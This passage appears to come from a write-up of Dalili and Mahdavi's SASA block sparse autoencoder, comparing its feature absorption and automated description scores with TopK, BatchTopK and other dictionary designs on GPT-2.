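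Scoring single coordinates also makes the mean harder to interpret, because rotating a block's axes could change the measured absorption without changing what the block represents. The family version of the test avoids this by scoring whole blocks. In that version, SASA had the lowest mean absorption in all nine settings, though only barely in one.

There was also less reason to expect an improvement on first letters, because a block for "short" can absorb "starts with S" just as a single latent can.

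### Describing what a block responds to

Ordinary latents scored higher than blocks on automated description. In this test, a language model writes a short description of when a unit is active, and the score is how accurately that description predicts activity on new text. Dalili and Mahdavi sampled 1,000 units from each dictionary, treating a whole block as one unit and the length of its contribution as its activity. With 24,576 columns and 120 active coordinates, SASA scored 83.2% and the ordinary designs scored 86.3% to 88.4%. Predictions were therefore wrong about 23% to 45% more often for blocks than for ordinary latents.

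The first version of the paper reported almost no gap between SASA (83.3%), TopK (83.1%) and BatchTopK (84.0%). The ReLU, gated and JumpReLU autoencoders scored between 66.9% and 71.0%, but their explained variance was 1.000, which suggests that they were hardly sparse and were therefore weak baselines.

Dalili and Mahdavi attribute a lower score to the purpose of a block, which is to represent several related directions together. Its description has to cover more varied text than the description of a latent that fires only on "Monday". A block dictionary also needs only 4,096 descriptions instead of 24,576, and a researcher might accept somewhat less accurate descriptions in return for having fewer to read. But each description explains only when the block opens. The test ignores the coordinates inside the block, so even a description with a perfect score would not explain how a weekday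 block represents Tuesday.

The less favourable explanation is that some blocks combine several concepts. Block 1473 in GPT-2 can still be read as a single concept of time, but other blocks might combine concepts with no common theme, and SASA's loss does not discourage this.

The synthetic test of the nuclear-norm penalty gives some support to this view. The test used 128 blocks of width 10 for 128 features, so every feature could have had its own block. Blocks that captured a one-dimensional feature had an average effective rank (the number of dimensions a block really uses) of 7.1 without the penalty and 4.2 with it, so even the penalized blocks carried several dimensions unrelated to the feature. It is unclear whether those dimensions held other features or only noise.

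Describing different regions of a block separately would help to show whether the block is merely broad or bundles several concepts. If it is broad, the descriptions should be variations on one theme, as with days and months. If it bundles concepts, the descriptions should be unrelated, and each should predict its own region much better than a single description predicts the whole block.
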